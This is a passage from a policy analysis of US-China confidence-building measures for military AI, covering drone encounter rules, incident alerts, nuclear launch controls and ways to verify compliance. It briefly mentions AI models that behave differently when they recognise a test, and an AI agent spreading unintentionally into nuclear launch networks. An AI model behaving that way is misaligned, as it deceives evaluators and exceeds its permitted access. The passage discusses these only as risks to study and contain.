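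Horowitz and Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement" along the same lines. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the PLA, also cited the 1972 agreement in February 2020 as an example for the United States and China, including on military AI. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief from 2021 to 2023, suggests also requiring a human to authorise any use of weapons in routine peacetime encounters, including by craft with AI (Sisson, *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a set of essays from the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue).

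With these rules in force, the encounter between the two robot boats might go as follows (the particular signals and distances are invented):

1. A week before the survey, the US Navy tells the Chinese navy where the boat will work, for how long, and that it is unarmed.
2. The boat broadcasts its nationality, the fact that nobody is aboard, and a radio frequency on which its operators will answer.
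3. When it loses its satellite link, it slows down, holds a steady course and switches to a signal that means "out of contact".
4. The Chinese boat recognises the signal and stays 500 metres away. Its operators may order a tow only if the American boat is about to endanger other ships.
5. If the boats still come too close, both turn to the right, as each side's programmers expected.
6. The Chinese boat can't fire until an officer on shore approves, and that officer can see the out-of-contact signal on the screen.
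7. The two navies' duty officers speak, and an American ship collects the boat.

The rules would prevent the sharp turn towards the frigate, and if it happened anyway, a person would have to decide what it meant. They would have done less in 2016, when the Chinese sailors heard the Americans' request and left with the drone anyway. Better communication would not have changed their minds. But China could not easily have called the drone unidentified if it had been broadcasting its owner's name, and Washington could have cited a specific broken rule.

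Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that the two countries have had encounter rules since 2014 and their pilots have still flown too close. Their best answer to this objection is that outsiders can watch what a robot boat does even though they can't read its code, so each side would at least know whether the other was keeping the rules. They also point to the border between China and India as a case where partial obedience can save lives. Agreements there did not prevent deadly clashes in 2020, but soldiers still mostly refrained from using firearms.

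Rules also fail when obeying them makes a weapon useless. Before the First World War, the law of the sea required an attacker to stop a merchant ship and see to its crew's safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do so could easily be sunk, so navies abandoned the rule. They would also abandon a requirement to broadcast if it applied to underwater drones that hunt submarines, because those drones have to hide. The requirement suits survey boats and surface patrols, which the other side can usually see anyway.

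States could mark their craft with paint, lights or radio signals to show how autonomous each one is, perhaps using the five levels that Chinese experts proposed to Fu and Allen's group, from "semi-automated" to "fully automated". But one boat can switch between levels during a trip, and a false or misunderstood marking could be worse than none. States could also keep autonomous craft out of certain areas, such as airliners' flight paths or disputed waters. However, the most dangerous waters are the ones both sides want to patrol, and a government that withdrew its craft might seem to be giving up its claim or its right to sail there.

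The two navies could begin without a new treaty by adding an annex on uncrewed craft to the 2014 rules, as they did for aircraft. Their officers discussed ways to improve safety at sea when they met in Shanghai in November 2026, Global Times reported.

### Incident alerts

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to encode, send and translate. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link between their capitals. They used a teleprinter, which gave leaders time to choose their words, and operators tested it every hour. The link proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* during their war with Egypt, a Soviet partner. The Soviet navy could see American aircraft heading towards the fighting but could not see why they were going. President Lyndon Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that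 the aircraft were going to investigate the attack.

An AI alert could work in the same way, by explaining something that the other side is about to see. With the robot boats, an American duty officer would report that a boat at a certain position had lost contact, was unarmed and would hold its course at three knots. The officer would also ask Chinese vessels to keep clear. Kahl wants the two governments to agree on standard procedures for such messages and a shared list of incident types. He also wants a way to check that a voice or text is genuine, because AI can now imitate an official. Melanie Sisson's essay in the same set offers a starting point for the list. It separates technical failures, such as a model's error or a distorted signal, from human decisions to disrupt or destroy something, and deliberate acts from accidental or unauthorised ones.

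Governments dislike admitting failures to a rival, but the sender of an alert would not have to explain why a system failed. It would only need to report where the system is, what it might do next and how to avoid it. A state could also sink a boat on purpose and then send an alert blaming its software. That excuse would be harder to believe if the state refused to help stop the craft or reported the same malfunction every month.

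Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, suggested at a discussion there on 6 October 2026 that the new incident channel begin with "selective sharing". According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), the two sides would first exchange limited information about worrying incidents, including some already public, and leave detailed reporting duties for later. This would let officials practise while disclosing little, but a channel limited to incidents that are already known would not help during a crisis. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue for such practice in the title of their article on the channel, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*.

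### Where the Cold War models fail for software

A captain who learned the new rules in 1972 would probably follow them in much the same way the next year, but a software update can change how every robot boat in a fleet behaves overnight. A fault in the update will appear in all of them at once. The navies would have to send a new notice whenever an update changed how the boats behave around other vessels, because the earlier one would no longer be accurate.

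The hotline also depended on leaders knowing what their own forces were doing. Johnson could explain the aircraft because American commanders had sent them. When an AI system behaves strangely, its engineers may need days to find out why, and an honest duty officer might have to say "we don't know". Chinese officers would have trouble telling that answer from a lie. An article in Lawfare makes a similar point about AI in general, that lying is easier when a technology reveals little about its owner's plans.

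Kissinger and Allison list other differences between nuclear weapons and AI. Governments built nuclear weapons, and each side could count them. Private companies lead in AI, its use is hard to observe, and it changes too fast for negotiations that last decades. Kahl adds that the same software can run on civilian and military networks, and that a drone with AI may look exactly like one without it. These differences are a bigger problem for limits on what a system contains than for encounter rules, which concern where a boat goes and whether it shoots.

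### Exchanging test practices

Kahl proposes that the two armed forces exchange their principles and procedures for testing AI in surveillance, command and weapons, but "not code". An American test official might explain how engineers check what a robot boat does when it loses its communications link, how many failures they accept and who can stop the boat from entering service. A Chinese counterpart would do the same, but neither would hand over results for a particular weapon. The United States already takes this approach to legal reviews of new weapons, promoting the practice but keeping its reviews secret. The exchange is meant to reduce accidents and each side's fear that the other is skipping tests to get ahead.

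If sharing safety and testing methods succeeds, the rival's weapons will work better. Horowitz and Scharre consider this the main drawback, which governments must weigh against the danger of a rival's unreliable weapons. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, offers a rule of thumb for making this tradeoff with advanced AI models. If a technique would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, Americans should want even an adversary to have it. When the details of a test method would reveal too much about how to create the dangerous ability, officials can discuss the general approach instead.

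Those percentages are illustrations, and nobody can measure safety and capability so precisely. The balance varies by system. The United States is safer if China's missile warning software raises fewer false alarms, or if a Chinese patrol boat operates safely when it loses contact. It gains nothing if a Chinese swarm finds American ships more reliably. An exchange could therefore begin with systems whose failures would endanger the other side, and leave out target recognition. However, missile warning is among the subjects both armed forces guard most closely.

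Sheehan sees a benefit in technical talks even if neither side learns a new technique. Officials can't simply believe a rival that says it takes a risk seriously, but in a long technical conversation they can usually tell whether it has thought the problem through. This gives them some evidence of the rival's competence, though not of its good intentions.

### A detailed rule on nuclear launch

The Lima statement left decisions on nuclear use to humans but did not specify how this would work. Horowitz and Scharre suggest two more specific commitments. States would rule out any system that launches nuclear weapons automatically, including one that retaliates after an attack has killed the country's leaders. They would also keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed submarines, bombers and other craft that are meant to return to base. Missiles would still be allowed because people control their launchers.

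The 2016 seizure shows the reason for the second commitment. Chinese sailors lifted an American drone out of the water with its mother ship nearby. If a drone carried a nuclear warhead, there would be no crew aboard to guard it from thieves or to override a software fault or a hacker.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, writing in the same collection as Kahl, argues that governments should also be able to show that human control is real, because the person in charge often gives only formal approval. To address this, a rule could cover the steps before a launch order. For example, it might require officers to check an AI system's warning against a different kind of sensor before passing it to the president, and to say which parts of the report came from software. This would reduce the risk of a launch on a false alarm.

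A government that fears a surprise attack on its leaders may feel less pressure to fire on an uncertain warning if it knows that its missiles will retaliate automatically. Horowitz and Scharre accept that banning automatic retaliation could make such a government more nervous. But they argue that states would probably sign a ban only if they already meant to keep humans in charge, so neither side would lose much if the other cheated. If so, the ban would also change little unless one side was later tempted to automate.

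### A ban on AI attacks on nuclear command and control

Kahl proposes adding to the Lima statement a pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other country's nuclear command, control and communications. Each president would make the pledge and then order the armed forces and intelligence agencies to keep AI tools away from those systems. A government whose warning screens suddenly went blank might think a nuclear attack was starting. An AI agent could cause such a failure without anyone intending it, for instance by spreading from an ordinary military network into one that carries launch orders.

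This is the hardest proposal to put into practice. Sun notes that many missiles, bombers and communications satellites serve both nuclear and conventional forces, and thinks separating the two roles is often impossible. In a war over Taiwan, American commanders might want to disable a Chinese satellite that directs attacks on their ships and also carries orders to nuclear missile units. If China declared the satellite off limits, it would also protect its conventional forces and show the Americans which links mattered most. If it declared nothing off limits, an American hacker could break the pledge unknowingly.

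Sun would focus on helping each side judge quickly whether a failure or an activation is related to nuclear weapons, including through better crisis communication. The presidents could also start with a narrower pledge covering only systems with no conventional role, such as the equipment that authenticates a launch order. There is little reason to limit even that pledge to AI, since a human hacker who disabled the equipment would cause the same panic.

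### What the AI Dialogue could take on

Most proposals that experts made for the AI Dialogue in 2026 concern civilian models. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose that government specialists meet regularly to compare how they test for a few dangers, such as help with cyber attacks or biological weapons. The two sides would not trade concessions. MacCarthy and Schonander reject two other proposals as too ambitious. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, proposed agreements that constrain both countries' AI, and the analyst Paul Triolo proposed "red lines" on subjects that include autonomous military escalation.

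At the October discussion at Brookings, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was not a suitable framework for now because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations. He preferred standards and guidelines. Sheehan suggested technical exchanges on models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and on how to build closed environments that can contain them. Chan hoped that the November session would produce a regular dialogue and a way to communicate about incidents that cross borders.

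Chinese experts have also tended to begin with civilian dangers. A 2026 article from Tsinghua CISS calls misuse by criminals and other non-state groups the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute explains why this appeals to Beijing. After Anthropic's Mythos, Chinese officials worried that American companies could build powerful hacking tools, deny China access to them and leave Chinese networks exposed. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, goes further than most by including military AI among the subjects for confidence-building.

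The military measures differ greatly in what they would cost. This table runs roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Measure | What each side must reveal | What each side must give up |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed definitions | How it uses certain terms, mostly from public documents | Nothing |
| Rule on nuclear launch | Little, unless it has to show how human control works | Automatic retaliation and nuclear-armed drones that return to base |
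| Incident alerts | Some failures, soon after they happen | The choice to stay silent |
| Encounter rules | Where some uncrewed craft are and how they will behave | Some freedom to crowd, tow or fire on the other's craft |
| Exchange of test practices | How it looks for faults in its systems | Perhaps a lead in reliability |
| Ban on AI attacks on nuclear command and control | Perhaps which systems carry nuclear orders | A wartime option against systems that also serve conventional forces |

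Washington and Beijing would rank these measures differently. China publishes less about its forces, so advance notices and test procedures would require it to give up more secrecy. The United States sends more ships and aircraft near China's coast than China sends near the US coast, so areas closed to uncrewed craft would restrict it more.

The trade officials who run the AI Dialogue could agree on definitions and set up civilian alerts themselves, but rules for encounters would have to involve the officers who already meet about safety at sea.

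## Could either side check that the other complies?

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their medium-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart with a detector that measured the neutrons from each missile. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes this detector and argues that nobody has an equivalent for AI. Inspectors cannot determine by measuring a drone from outside whether a person or a program will decide to fire.

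Washington and Beijing could check compliance with many rules about where machines go and some rules about the largest computer systems, but with hardly any rules about who makes a decision.

### Why a drone is harder to check than a missile

Suppose the two countries agree that a person must approve every strike by an armed drone. A drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't can have identical hardware and differ by a single software setting. An inspector could read all the code and certify the drone, and the next day its owner could send a different version to the whole fleet. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, consider inspections a weak solution until someone solves this problem. Building forbidden missiles, by contrast, takes months and requires factories that satellites can photograph.

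Reading the code also exposes secrets, because a program that recognises tanks can show an enemy how to disguise them. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) quote the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who see this as an important obstacle to arms control because the openness that reassures one side may also reveal the other's weaknesses, which it could exploit in a war. The trade-off is severe for target recognition but mild for a patrol boat's manoeuvres, which anyone nearby can watch. Even an inspector with full access might learn little, because machine learning can produce software that the best engineers cannot decipher (Mittelsteadt, *AI Verification*, 2021).

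Each country can already see a good deal of what the other is doing. Satellites show data centres and their power supplies, and trade records give some idea of who has advanced chips. Each country also uses ships, aircraft and radio receivers to monitor the other's exercises and deployments. If drones in an exercise keep attacking after their own side cuts the radio link, an observer can tell that they are able to act alone. But the same drones may wait for orders whenever the link works, and intercepting signals between a drone and its base doesn't reveal whether a person at the base made any decisions.

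### What each method could detect

The simplest method is a declaration, in which each government could report how many armed drones it has, which of them can select targets, and how an operator approves a strike. A declaration alone wouldn't expose a lie, but it would give the other side's intelligence agencies specific claims to compare with what they find. But it would also draw their attention to what was declared. International nuclear inspections once concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023).

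Spies and intercepted messages are better suited to finding what a government left out, and they might reveal an order that lets software fire by itself. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) add two methods that governments could arrange together: protected channels for whistleblowers and interviews with staff. Both need little preparation, but their success depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues had in mind large AI projects that employ many people, whereas a military unit changing one setting on a drone may need only a few, all under orders to keep quiet.

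Inspectors could also watch tests. In one trial, a drone would find a target, request permission to fire, receive no answer and have to hold its fire. Passing would show that the tested version waits under those conditions. Mittelsteadt proposes a way to learn more without opening all the code. The owner keeps most of the drone's software closed, and inspectors assume that it contains AI. They can examine the part that releases the weapon and a short program that controls which commands reach it. That program may accept target coordinates from an AI system, but it accepts an order to fire only from a person's console. Inspectors would then have to understand only this program and trace where its orders come from. Armed forces would probably have to redesign their weapons to separate the software this way, which would take years.

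Mittelsteadt suggests catching later changes with cryptographic hashing, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, 64 characters long in one common method. Changing a single letter in the file would produce a very different fingerprint. Because nobody can practically work back from the fingerprint to the file, an inspector could keep a fingerprint of the guard program without keeping the program, and compare it on the next visit. But routine repairs also change the fingerprint, and a match shows only that the code is the same, not who approved a strike.

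A tamper-evident log of human authorisation would try to record who did. Engineers could combine hashing with signed orders, for example as follows:

1. Each operator has a personal digital key, and the drone fires only on an order signed with such a key.
2. The system records the order, the time, the target and what the operator's screen showed.
3. Each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, so altering an old entry would change every later fingerprint.
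4. Every day the owner sends the other government the latest fingerprint, which reveals nothing about operations.
5. After a disputed strike, the owner discloses the relevant entries, and the other government checks them against the fingerprints it already holds.

The log would reveal whether anyone had altered or deleted an entry after the daily report. It could also reveal careless approval, since 200 signatures in one minute would show that nobody had time to judge the targets. But it could not show whether a program had used the officer's key, and it would contain nothing about drones that the owner never connected to it. A government at war would also be reluctant to show its enemy what its operators saw.

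Mittelsteadt's most ambitious idea is a sensor that picks up the faint radiation a computer gives off as it runs and reports any unusual pattern. Researchers who tested nearly the same idea detected malicious software more than 99% of the time. But worn circuits, power lines and radar jamming also change the radiation, and a military drone is likely to encounter jamming.

Monitoring computing power suits limits on AI that uses thousands of advanced chips for months. Baker and colleagues studied how governments could check such limits and described six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence gathering. Together, they would help show whether known data centres are doing what their owners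 declared and whether others are hidden. A country will probably be able to evade the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

This kind of monitoring could reveal the training of a very large military model. It would miss most of the software in a drone because, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge, small AI systems may often be enough for narrow military purposes. Monitoring large data centres could also expose secrets. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. Monitors who check those runs could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do national security work. A government that fears this will release less data, which leaves its rival less certain and more likely to demand further access.

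| Method | What it could reveal | What it would miss | Is it ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Statements that conflict with other evidence | Whatever a government leaves out | Yes |
| Intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers | Secret orders and hidden sites | Secrets that few people share | Yes, but with uncertain results |
| Watching tests | Whether the tested version waits for approval | Later software changes | Yes, if both sides allow visits |
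| Inspecting the firing controls | Whether AI could send the order to fire | Weapons outside the inspection | No, it probably needs redesigned weapons |
| Software fingerprints | Changes since the last inspection | Who approved a strike | The mathematics is, but trusted devices for weapons are not |
| Authorisation logs | Altered or deleted records | Misused keys and unlogged weapons | No, not for use between rivals |
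| Monitoring computing power | Large training runs | Small military programs | Only the methods that rely on people |

Commercial security tools may not close the gaps. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, is cautiously optimistic about checking compliance with AI agreements, but would be surprised if these tools protected secrets as well as states demand in arms control.

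Scharre and Lamberth suggest avoiding part of the problem with rules that cover only what outsiders can see. Rules for how uncrewed ships behave near other ships would qualify, because the crews of those ships can watch. Governments could also ban all small armed drones, whatever their software. Cold War treaties took this approach by banning whole classes of missiles, not just those with nuclear warheads. But a ban on all small armed drones would include remotely piloted ones, and both armed forces are unlikely to agree to give those up.

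### How much checking would be enough?

Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator whom Mittelsteadt quotes, wanted verification to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit of it. He did not expect it to catch every violation. Mathematicians study such problems as inspection games, in which one party checks on another that may gain by breaking a rule (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, *Inspection games in arms control*, 1996).

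Suppose a country neither gains nor loses by complying, gains 2 points if it cheats undetected, and loses 6 if its cheating is detected. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating yields an average of 2(1 − *p*) − 6*p* points, or 2 − 8*p*. This is zero when *p* is 25%, so above that chance the country does better by complying. In general, the threshold is the gain from undetected cheating divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from detected cheating.

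Fairly weak checks can therefore deter cheating if the penalty is large enough. Between rivals, however, the country that discovers a violation has to impose the penalty itself, for example by resuming its own programme or ending trade talks, because no court will. If it only complained, and the cheat lost 1 point instead of 6, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating would rise to 67%. If undetected cheating gained 18 points because it could decide a war, that chance would have to reach 75% even with the original penalty. Limits on minor advantages are thus easier to police than limits on decisive ones.

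Monitoring that deters cheating also may not protect against a country that cheats anyway. If the chance of detection is 25%, that country will get away with it three times in four. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds a similar gap in a model of two powers that agree to pause the development of advanced AI. With the payoffs Gan chose for illustration, a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, but a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time.

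In Gan's model, a weaker power that began cheating at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up, but one that began two years later would need less than six, because computing power keeps growing. Inspections that were fast enough at first would therefore become too slow. For drone software, they would be too slow from the first day, since an owner could change the software just before a battle.

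The other calculation shows that most alarms can be false when violations are rare. Suppose 1 site in 100 violates an agreement, and a check catches 90% of violations but also raises an alarm at 5% of innocent sites. Among 10,000 sites, 100 violate the agreement, and the check catches 90 of them. It also raises an alarm at 495 of the 9,900 innocent sites, so only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are correct.

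A government that treated each alarm as proof would falsely accuse its rival more than five times for every correct accusation, and the agreement would probably collapse. An alarm should therefore lead to another check. If a second method has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, two alarms at one site are right about 77% of the time. Only about 1 in 1,000 of the sites that pass the first check is in violation, so the system is much better at reassuring a rival than at proving guilt. But a second check at an innocent site may expose secrets, so false alarms can do harm even if nobody makes an accusation.

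Officials may also interpret the same alarm very differently. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, shows that a reasonable person's conclusion should depend on how likely a violation seemed beforehand. In this example, even if both do the arithmetic correctly, an official who already thought that half the sites were cheating would be 95% sure after an alarm, while a colleague who expected 1 in 100 would be 15% sure. If the two governments wait until the first alarm to decide what counts as enough evidence, they may base that decision on distrust.

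O'Neill also found that better checks can leave a government less certain that an alarm is real. Suppose a new check catches 95% of violations, halves the false alarm rate to 2.5%, and deters nine out of ten violators. Fewer than 4% of alarms would now indicate a real violation, even though the agreement was working much better. Politicians who demand unambiguous evidence may therefore reject a system that deters cheating well.

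Technical experts can't decide how much doubt about compliance a government should accept. In early 1963, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could spy. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments. The two sides had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. Negotiators on military AI could likewise leave out whatever they can't agree to inspect, including how each side's weapons choose targets.

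### Is a promise worth anything if nobody can check it?

Sceptics answer that a promise without verification is worthless, or even helps the less scrupulous party. Mittelsteadt writes that AI arms control "lacks teeth" without verification. Their best example is the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which has no inspection system. The United States had already given up its biological weapons, but the Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly built an enormous programme.

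Each side could believe that it alone would keep its word. American sceptics could argue that Congress, courts and reporters are more likely to uncover a secret violation in the United States than in China, so the same promise would constrain the United States more. Chinese officials could answer that the National Security Agency hid its worldwide surveillance for years, until Edward Snowden revealed it in 2013.

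The opposing view is that some promises need no checking because breaking them would hurt the country that broke them. A country whose software launched nuclear missiles by mistake would invite nuclear retaliation, so its leaders have reason to keep people in charge of launches whatever their rival does. Horowitz and Scharre argue for banning automatic retaliation partly on these grounds.

Scharre and Lamberth list several agreements without formal inspections, including the 1925 ban on using poison gas. Germany did not use gas in the Second World War against powers that could retaliate with it. But fear of retaliation can enforce a rule only when the victim can recognise a violation. Soldiers know when they have been gassed, but the crew of a ship hit by a drone would not know whether a person had approved the strike.

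Human control of nuclear launch fits the second view best. Scharre and Lamberth note that a rival probably could not observe what AI does in nuclear command, so checking would help little. Self-interest gives each government much of its reason to comply, although it might not stop one that feared a surprise attack on its leaders from automating launch. It is also weaker protection against relying too much on AI warnings. A promise to keep humans in control is still worth having because it demands little of either country and gives officials who oppose automation something to cite. Neither country should drop its own precautions because the other has made that promise.

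A rule that a person must approve each drone strike would be hard to verify, as the sceptics argue. Breaking it would give a country a large advantage in a war, because a drone that needs no approval can keep fighting when the enemy jams its radio link. The chance of detection is small, and the battle might be over before anyone found proof, so cheating would probably be worth the risk. Inspecting firing controls and authorisation logs might change that one day, but until then the rule would mainly restrain whichever side took it more seriously.

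Both countries would have reason to keep a ban on using AI to attack nuclear command and control, since an intrusion might provoke a nuclear war neither wants. But they would also have reason to break it, because secret access to a rival's launch network could be valuable in a war. The victim may detect an intrusion without inspectors but not know who was responsible. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a warning from American and Chinese experts that each government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked.

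Investigators would find it even harder to prove that an AI agent, rather than a human hacker, had carried out the attack. A ban on all cyber attacks against those systems would remove that question, so the victim would only have to establish who was responsible. The accused government could help by sharing its records quickly, but those records might reveal other secret operations.

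## Why do the two governments distrust each other's offers of talks?

Neither government could check most promises about military AI, so each has to decide how far to believe the other. Many American officials suspect that Beijing enters talks to gain time, information or technology, while many Chinese officials suspect that Washington wants talks to protect its lead and make its patrols near China safer. Both governments have put much of their case in writing.

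### Washington's suspicions

*Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the Department of War's yearly report to Congress, concluded that China has cancelled military meetings so often that it seems to use them "to punish or reward" the United States rather than value them for keeping the peace. The Pentagon also wrote that Beijing wanted working-level contact in 2024 partly to gauge American intentions and shape American behaviour. That complaint is weak by itself, because letting a rival gauge one's intentions is much of the point of such talks, but it becomes serious if Chinese officers listen and say little in return.

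Secrecy and purges make it hard for Chinese officers to say much. *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* (Erickson, 2025) highlights the Pentagon's account of widespread removals of Chinese generals and admirals, some not previously public. In January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the country's most senior general, and Liu Zhenli, who had taken General Brown's video call in December 2023. American officers therefore can't count on a Chinese contact still being in post a year later. The Chinese officers who remain have even more reason to stick to what their superiors have approved.

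American officials also point to China's conduct between meetings. The Pentagon accuses Chinese hackers of infiltrating American critical infrastructure in a campaign called Volt Typhoon, which could help China disrupt American forces in a war. China denies responsibility. In the spring of 2026 Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Much of this dispute is about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers to give it some of the same abilities. An official who believes China is copying American models will also worry about what Chinese engineers might learn from talks about how to test them.

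Suspicion that Beijing is stalling extends beyond AI. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) judged that Xi appeared to be using talk of "strategic stability" in May to prolong the trade truce and gain time and strategic space. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported a Pentagon finding that China's armed forces had "no appetite" for nuclear arms control talks.

### Beijing's suspicions

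China sets out its position most fully in a white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, which the State Council Information Office published in November 2025. In it, China accuses "a certain country", plainly the United States, of seeking "absolute strategic superiority", stationing medium-range missiles in Asia and walking out of arms control agreements. Trump did leave the 1987 missile treaty in 2019, blaming Russian violations, and in 2024 American forces took to the Philippines a launcher for missiles that the treaty would have banned. Chinese officials can conclude from this that the United States observes limits on its weapons only when those limits suit it.

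The white paper also calls it "hypocritical" to create crises while urging lower nuclear risks. This resembles the Chinese complaint that a hotline is like a seat belt for a speeding driver. China has the same objection to American "guardrails" for encounters at sea, because it wants fewer American ships and drones near its coast.

The Chinese government says each nuclear power should decide for itself what to reveal, and that openness about intentions and policies matters most. It cites its promise never to use nuclear weapons first as the best example. The country with fewer weapons has more to lose by showing where they are, because its enemy might be able to destroy them all. *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* (Rust, 2025) says that more detailed openness about China's arsenal was never likely. Americans reply that a government can change its intentions overnight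 but needs years to build missiles. The Chinese argument is also weaker for small drones, because China makes most of the world's supply and would be the stronger side.

Beijing believes the United States broke a promise about Taiwan. In a joint communiqué of August 1982, the United States said it intended to reduce its arms sales to Taiwan gradually. American officials say this depended on China pursuing a peaceful solution, a condition Beijing does not accept. Trump has since called the sales "a very good negotiating chip", and in September 2026 a White House review was still holding up a package worth more than $14 billion, according to the Heritage Foundation (2026). Other officials insisted that policy had not changed. Chinese negotiators could reasonably infer that pressure works, while Taiwan's supporters in Congress could infer that talks with Beijing harm Taiwan's interests.

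Many Chinese scholars, especially in defence and security, think AI safety talks are a trap to slow China down, according to Jiang Tianjiao, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai who supports dialogue. He described their view in *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race?*, a New York Times article reprinted by News Times. As proof, these scholars cite Trump's loosening of AI rules at home while Americans urge caution on everyone else. But Trump has mostly resisted binding limits, which a government setting such a trap would presumably press for.

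Chinese state media and commentators said in July 2026 that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead, Asia Times (2026) reported. Bessent had said two months earlier that talks were possible because America was ahead. If each side thinks the other agreed to talk out of weakness, neither has much reason to offer a concession.

### Mismatched counterparts

The People's Liberation Army belongs to the Communist Party, and Xi commands it as chairman of the Central Military Commission. An American defence secretary ranks directly below the president in the chain of command, while a Chinese defence minister commands no troops and mainly handles relations with foreign armed forces. In 2021 Austin asked to speak to a vice-chairman of the commission, who had authority over the forces, but Beijing considered the minister his proper counterpart. Dong Jun, whom Hegseth met in Malaysia,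 became minister in December 2023 without a seat on the commission.

The two militaries also divide the region differently. One American admiral commands US forces across the Indo-Pacific, whereas China splits its coast among several theatre commands. In September 2024 that admiral spoke by video to the head of China's Southern Theatre Command, which covers the South China Sea. The Eastern Theatre Command would handle a clash near Taiwan, so the admiral would need to reach a different general.

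The AI Dialogue does not require anyone from either military to take part. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argued in May 2026 that Bessent's Treasury Department should not be setting technical norms for AI safety, and raised the concern that financial officials would want a signed deal to show for a summit. It also criticized Beijing for sending diplomats rather than engineers to Geneva. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry the same month who would lead the Chinese side of new talks, and the ministry said it had no information.

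American policy can also change with each president. The last Pentagon reports under Biden stressed the growing challenge from China's armed forces. The first report of Trump's second term opens with an assurance that America does not seek to "strangle, dominate, or humiliate" China, but also warns that China expects to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. Chinese officials have to guess which messages will outlast Trump, whose term ends in January 2029. Xi has no term limit, so Americans have less reason to fear a sudden change of leader, but he can reverse a policy without explaining himself to a legislature or the press.

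### Trump's "exactly where it is"

Trump's position changed within two months. On 24 September 2026, the day he received Xi at the White House, he posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and added, "That is China's position also", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The Business Times' *Under human control* (2026) reported that Xi called the same day for AI to be kept under human control. Xi's call doesn't commit China to any particular limit, but it is hard to reconcile with Trump's description of China's position.

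Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that officials were discussing guardrails while Trump was rejecting them in public. Two days after Trump's post, the governments announced the incident channel, and by late November he was calling guardrails good. A Chinese official could see this as progress, or as a reason not to rely on what Trump says in a given week.

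### Politics at home

In Congress, suspicion of China is much safer politically than cooperation with it. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, titled his January 2026 testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, called Beijing's claim to be the more responsible power "far from the reality" in its *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025).

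Senator Bernie Sanders brought Chinese and American researchers together in Washington to discuss how the two countries could reduce AI's dangers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly criticised him for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". By September, Bessent was also discussing those dangers with a Chinese vice premier.

Chinese officials also face political pressure. The Pentagon believes that the Communist Party is very sensitive to charges that it fails to defend the country's interests, and that Beijing may cut off contact to look strong after what it sees as a provocation. Few Chinese officials would want to defend an American proposal on drones in the same week as an American arms sale to Taiwan.

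The distrust also affects scientists. In 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, said they would refuse papers from institutions under American sanctions, which include several major Chinese ones. They backed down, but many Chinese scholars said they would boycott the conference. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University told the New York Times that the most useful thing Trump and Xi could do was signal that cooperation on AI is politically acceptable.

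### The case against

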